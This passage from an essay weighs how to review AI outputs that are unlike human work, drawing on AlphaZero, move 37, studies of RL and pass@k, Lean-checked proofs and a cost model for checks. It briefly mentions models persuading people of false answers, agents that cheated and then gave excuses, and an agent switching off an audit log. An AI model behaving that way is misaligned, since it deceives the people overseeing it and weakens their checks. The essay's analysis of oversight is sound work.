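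The study does not establish that either the programs or novelty caused the improvement. Professionals now train with programs like KataGo, so it may rate players more highly if they have adopted its style. A novel sequence can also consist entirely of common moves in a new order, so the results apply only loosely to a flag for improbable moves. Applying a human-likeness estimate to the same games could show how quality varies with surprisal.

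### Whether people can learn an unhuman move

Reviewers may reject a good output because they don't understand it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether four of the world's top chess grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero, which had taught itself the game. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal states for patterns behind its plans. They kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples, then turned each one into a set of puzzles.

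The grandmasters solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, which are enough to work out the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
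| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's calculations, and the later puzzles may have been easier.

In one position, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on its natural square immediately. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack from another square, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then retreated it to the natural square. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before the training and two of four afterwards. The training failed to convey another idea, which was to give up material for space. A grandmaster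 found AlphaZero's move before the training but rejected it in a new position afterwards, because the opponent seemed to keep the extra material.

The explanations in this experiment were examples and lines of play, without words. They worked to some extent, but Schut and colleagues had chosen ideas because they were teachable, so the results probably overstate how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn.

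Go players have debated online whether anyone can explain move 37, and KataGo's main developer doubted that anyone could do it in words. The lines of play that follow the move are fairly simple, but it is hard to judge which of the resulting positions will be better 50 or 100 moves later. Professionals may have acquired some of this judgement since 2016 by practising with programs, mostly without being able to put it into words. Another player thought that people call a move alien only until they learn why it works. A move that looks inspired by human standards can also be a routine choice for a strong program. KataGo's developer reported that a recent network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search, whereas Google put the chance of a person playing it at 1 in 10,000.

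### Rare answers or new abilities

How much a language model loses by staying close to its base model depends on what training on rewards adds. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training creates new abilities or only makes rare answers common. The dispute mainly concerns tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

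In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with many. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models also gave high probability to the trained models' answers, although this test used only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes correct answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning.

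One objection is that a model given enough attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that by this measure training helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand for lucky guesses on 25 hard school problems that a base model solved, and found at least one answer with correct reasoning for 24 of them.

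Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models before and after training, question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts for each. In their six main comparisons, at most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were ones the base model had not. After training, one model solved 48 new questions but no longer solved 175 that it had solved before. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training. The base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

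There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities, most of it from artificial tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts but always solved after training in stages. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model on chains of symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what it had learned before reinforcement learning. Training with rewards then led it to merge several steps into one and to solve problems it had rarely solved before, even with far more attempts. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that training can combine skills in new ways if the model already has each basic skill, and otherwise mostly amplifies existing behaviour.

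*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if none of a model's attempts succeeds, there is no success to reward. Training in stages avoids this by starting with tasks the model can sometimes solve. Lyu and colleagues found that training likewise did not reinforce cheating tricks that were too rare. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that a model's range may first shrink and later expand, so each side of the dispute could be right about a different phase of training.

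To judge what a KL penalty rules out, it is more useful to ask how improbable a correct answer was than whether the ability is new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, as Wu and colleagues note, so no answer is strictly impossible. Suppose the base model h answers a problem correctly with probability p. By the earlier formula for the one-in-a-million event, the smallest possible divergence for a policy π that always answers correctly is

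D(π ‖ h) = ln(1/p).

| Base model's chance of a correct answer | Minimum divergence |
|---|---|
| 23.5% (average for the 29 problems above) | 1.4 nats |
| 1 in 64 | 4.2 nats |
| 1 in 16,384 | 9.7 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 nats |

A budget of 10 nats per answer would in principle allow nearly everything Wu and colleagues could detect in the base models. Real training uses more, because it also changes the model's style. A flag would be stricter than the budget. If it stopped every kind of solution that the base model produces less than once in 1,000 attempts, it would always hold back the answers in the last two rows.

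A KL penalty does not necessarily preserve variety either. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, accuracy on the first attempt stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. These figures also all measure distance from a base model, which may be a poor guide to what is unusual for people. A proof technique that a small base model uses once in 10,000 attempts could be routine for a mathematician.

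### Proofs that a computer can check

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests this may be the "Move 37 moment" of mathematics.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was, by most measures, very unlike human work. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and came with no readable paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. People also had reason to be suspicious, because Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that claimed proofs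 appear every year and almost all are wrong.

The check took one day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves it, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four checks of his own and found no errors. None of these checks depended on whether a person might have written the proof.

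A human-likeness estimate would have been misleading for the Riemann Hypothesis proof checked in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that a 940-page draft proof written by a person appeared on the same day, and that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. The estimate would also have depended on whether it measured the Lean-checked proof's text or its methods. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that this proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, so its methods may be much less unusual than its text.

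Four days later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which means that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A reviewer who judged the result by its plausibility might have rejected it. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and several mathematicians soon found their own proofs of it. By the end of that month, Shpilka (2026) had written up the method for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the November proof's Lean code, which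 two checking programs accepted.

A formal check covers only the statement it is given and does not reveal what else in a proof is valuable. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the matrix proof contained a separate advance on the minimum size of certain logic circuits. OpenAI had not noticed it, and two outside mathematicians found it by reading the proof.

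Many results have no formal check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes an October release on 372 mathematical problems. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had put 300 main results from the 719 remaining manuscripts into Lean, and mathematicians complained that they were left to check the rest. A human-likeness estimate could be more useful for these unchecked results, for example by directing readers to the strangest steps first. But it would probably have missed the known mistake, a sign error in the three withdrawn manuscripts, because people often make sign errors.

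### Forbidding, delaying, explaining and checking

The easiest way for a developer to handle unlikely outputs is to forbid them, but this also loses every good new one. Forbidding them is reasonable when the usual alternative is nearly as good, as it often was in the piKL experiments, where a mild pull towards human moves did not make play weaker. It would be a very bad rule when the usual alternative is much worse, as it would be if the unlikely output were a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

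A delay preserves the idea, but it helps only if something useful happens in the meantime. If the agent with the full disk has to wait an hour before it switches off the audit log, an administrator can copy the log to another machine. Without an administrator, the disk just fills up during the delay. Waiting also does much less harm to a proof than to a move in a timed game.

Getting an explanation of a result can take far longer than checking it. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that formal verification alone does not satisfy the institute's rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from AI systems, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.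 The institute can delay a prize until mathematicians understand the proof, but if the same rule applied to using the result, a correct theorem might be unavailable for years.

Understanding is valuable in itself, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes doubts about how useful a proof is if nobody can learn from it. But an explanation is a weak test of safety, because trained models can learn to persuade people of false answers, and AI judges often accepted elaborate excuses from agents that had cheated. Asking for something the reviewer can test is safer, such as the lines of play that AlphaZero gave the grandmasters or a trial run on a copy of the server.

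There may be no automatic way to test the most original ideas. Hassabis argues that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go, not just finding a new strategy for it. A program can estimate whether a new move improves the chance of winning, but it can't determine in the same way whether a new game is worth playing.

### When a check is worth its price

A small example with invented numbers shows how these choices depend on costs. A harmful output costs 100 hours of work. A good novelty saves 20 hours compared with the usual approach. Forbidding an output costs one hour, because somebody has to find another way to do the job. If a check is always right, the average losses per output are

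released: 100 × share of harmful outputs,

forbidden: 1 + 20 × share of good novelties,

checked: the time the check takes.

(The example ignores the time needed to replace harmful outputs that a check has stopped.)

| Human-likeness estimate | Harmful | Good novelties | Loss if released | Loss if forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 0% | 0.01 hours | 1.0 hours |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
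| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 4% | 1 hour | 1.8 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 hours | 3.0 hours |

The developer should choose the option with the smallest loss in each row. If a check takes 5 minutes (0.08 hours), the developer should check everything below 1 in 100. With a 30-minute check, the best threshold falls to 1 in 1,000, and with a two-hour check it falls to 1 in 10,000. If a check takes five hours, the developer should forbid the outputs in the last row, because forbidding them loses only three hours. But if 30% of those outputs were good novelties, forbidding them would lose seven hours, and the five-hour check would be the better option.

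The estimate is unnecessary when checks are very quick. Even in the first row, releasing an output without a check leads to an average loss of 0.01 hours, so any reliable check that takes less than 36 seconds should cover every output. A proof checker may well be this quick for an AI system that produces many short formal proofs.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each output stops all the harmful ones but also rejects half of the good novelties, as the commentators might have done with move 37. In the third row, the expected loss from a review is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 4% × 20 = 0.9 hours, slightly less than from releasing the output. If good novelties were twice as common, at 8%, the expected loss from a review would rise to 1.3 hours, and the best threshold would move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A developer who expects more good ideas from a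 system should therefore flag fewer of its outputs or find better reviewers.

The table assumes that harm becomes ten times as common with each step down. Developers would have to measure this for their own systems and repeat the measurement from time to time, because the pattern can change. The gap in quality between novel and familiar Go moves, for example, nearly disappeared within a few years. If 0.1% of outputs were harmful in every row, releasing one would lose 0.1 hours (6 minutes) on average, so a 5-minute check would be worthwhile for all outputs and a 30-minute check for none, however human-like they were.
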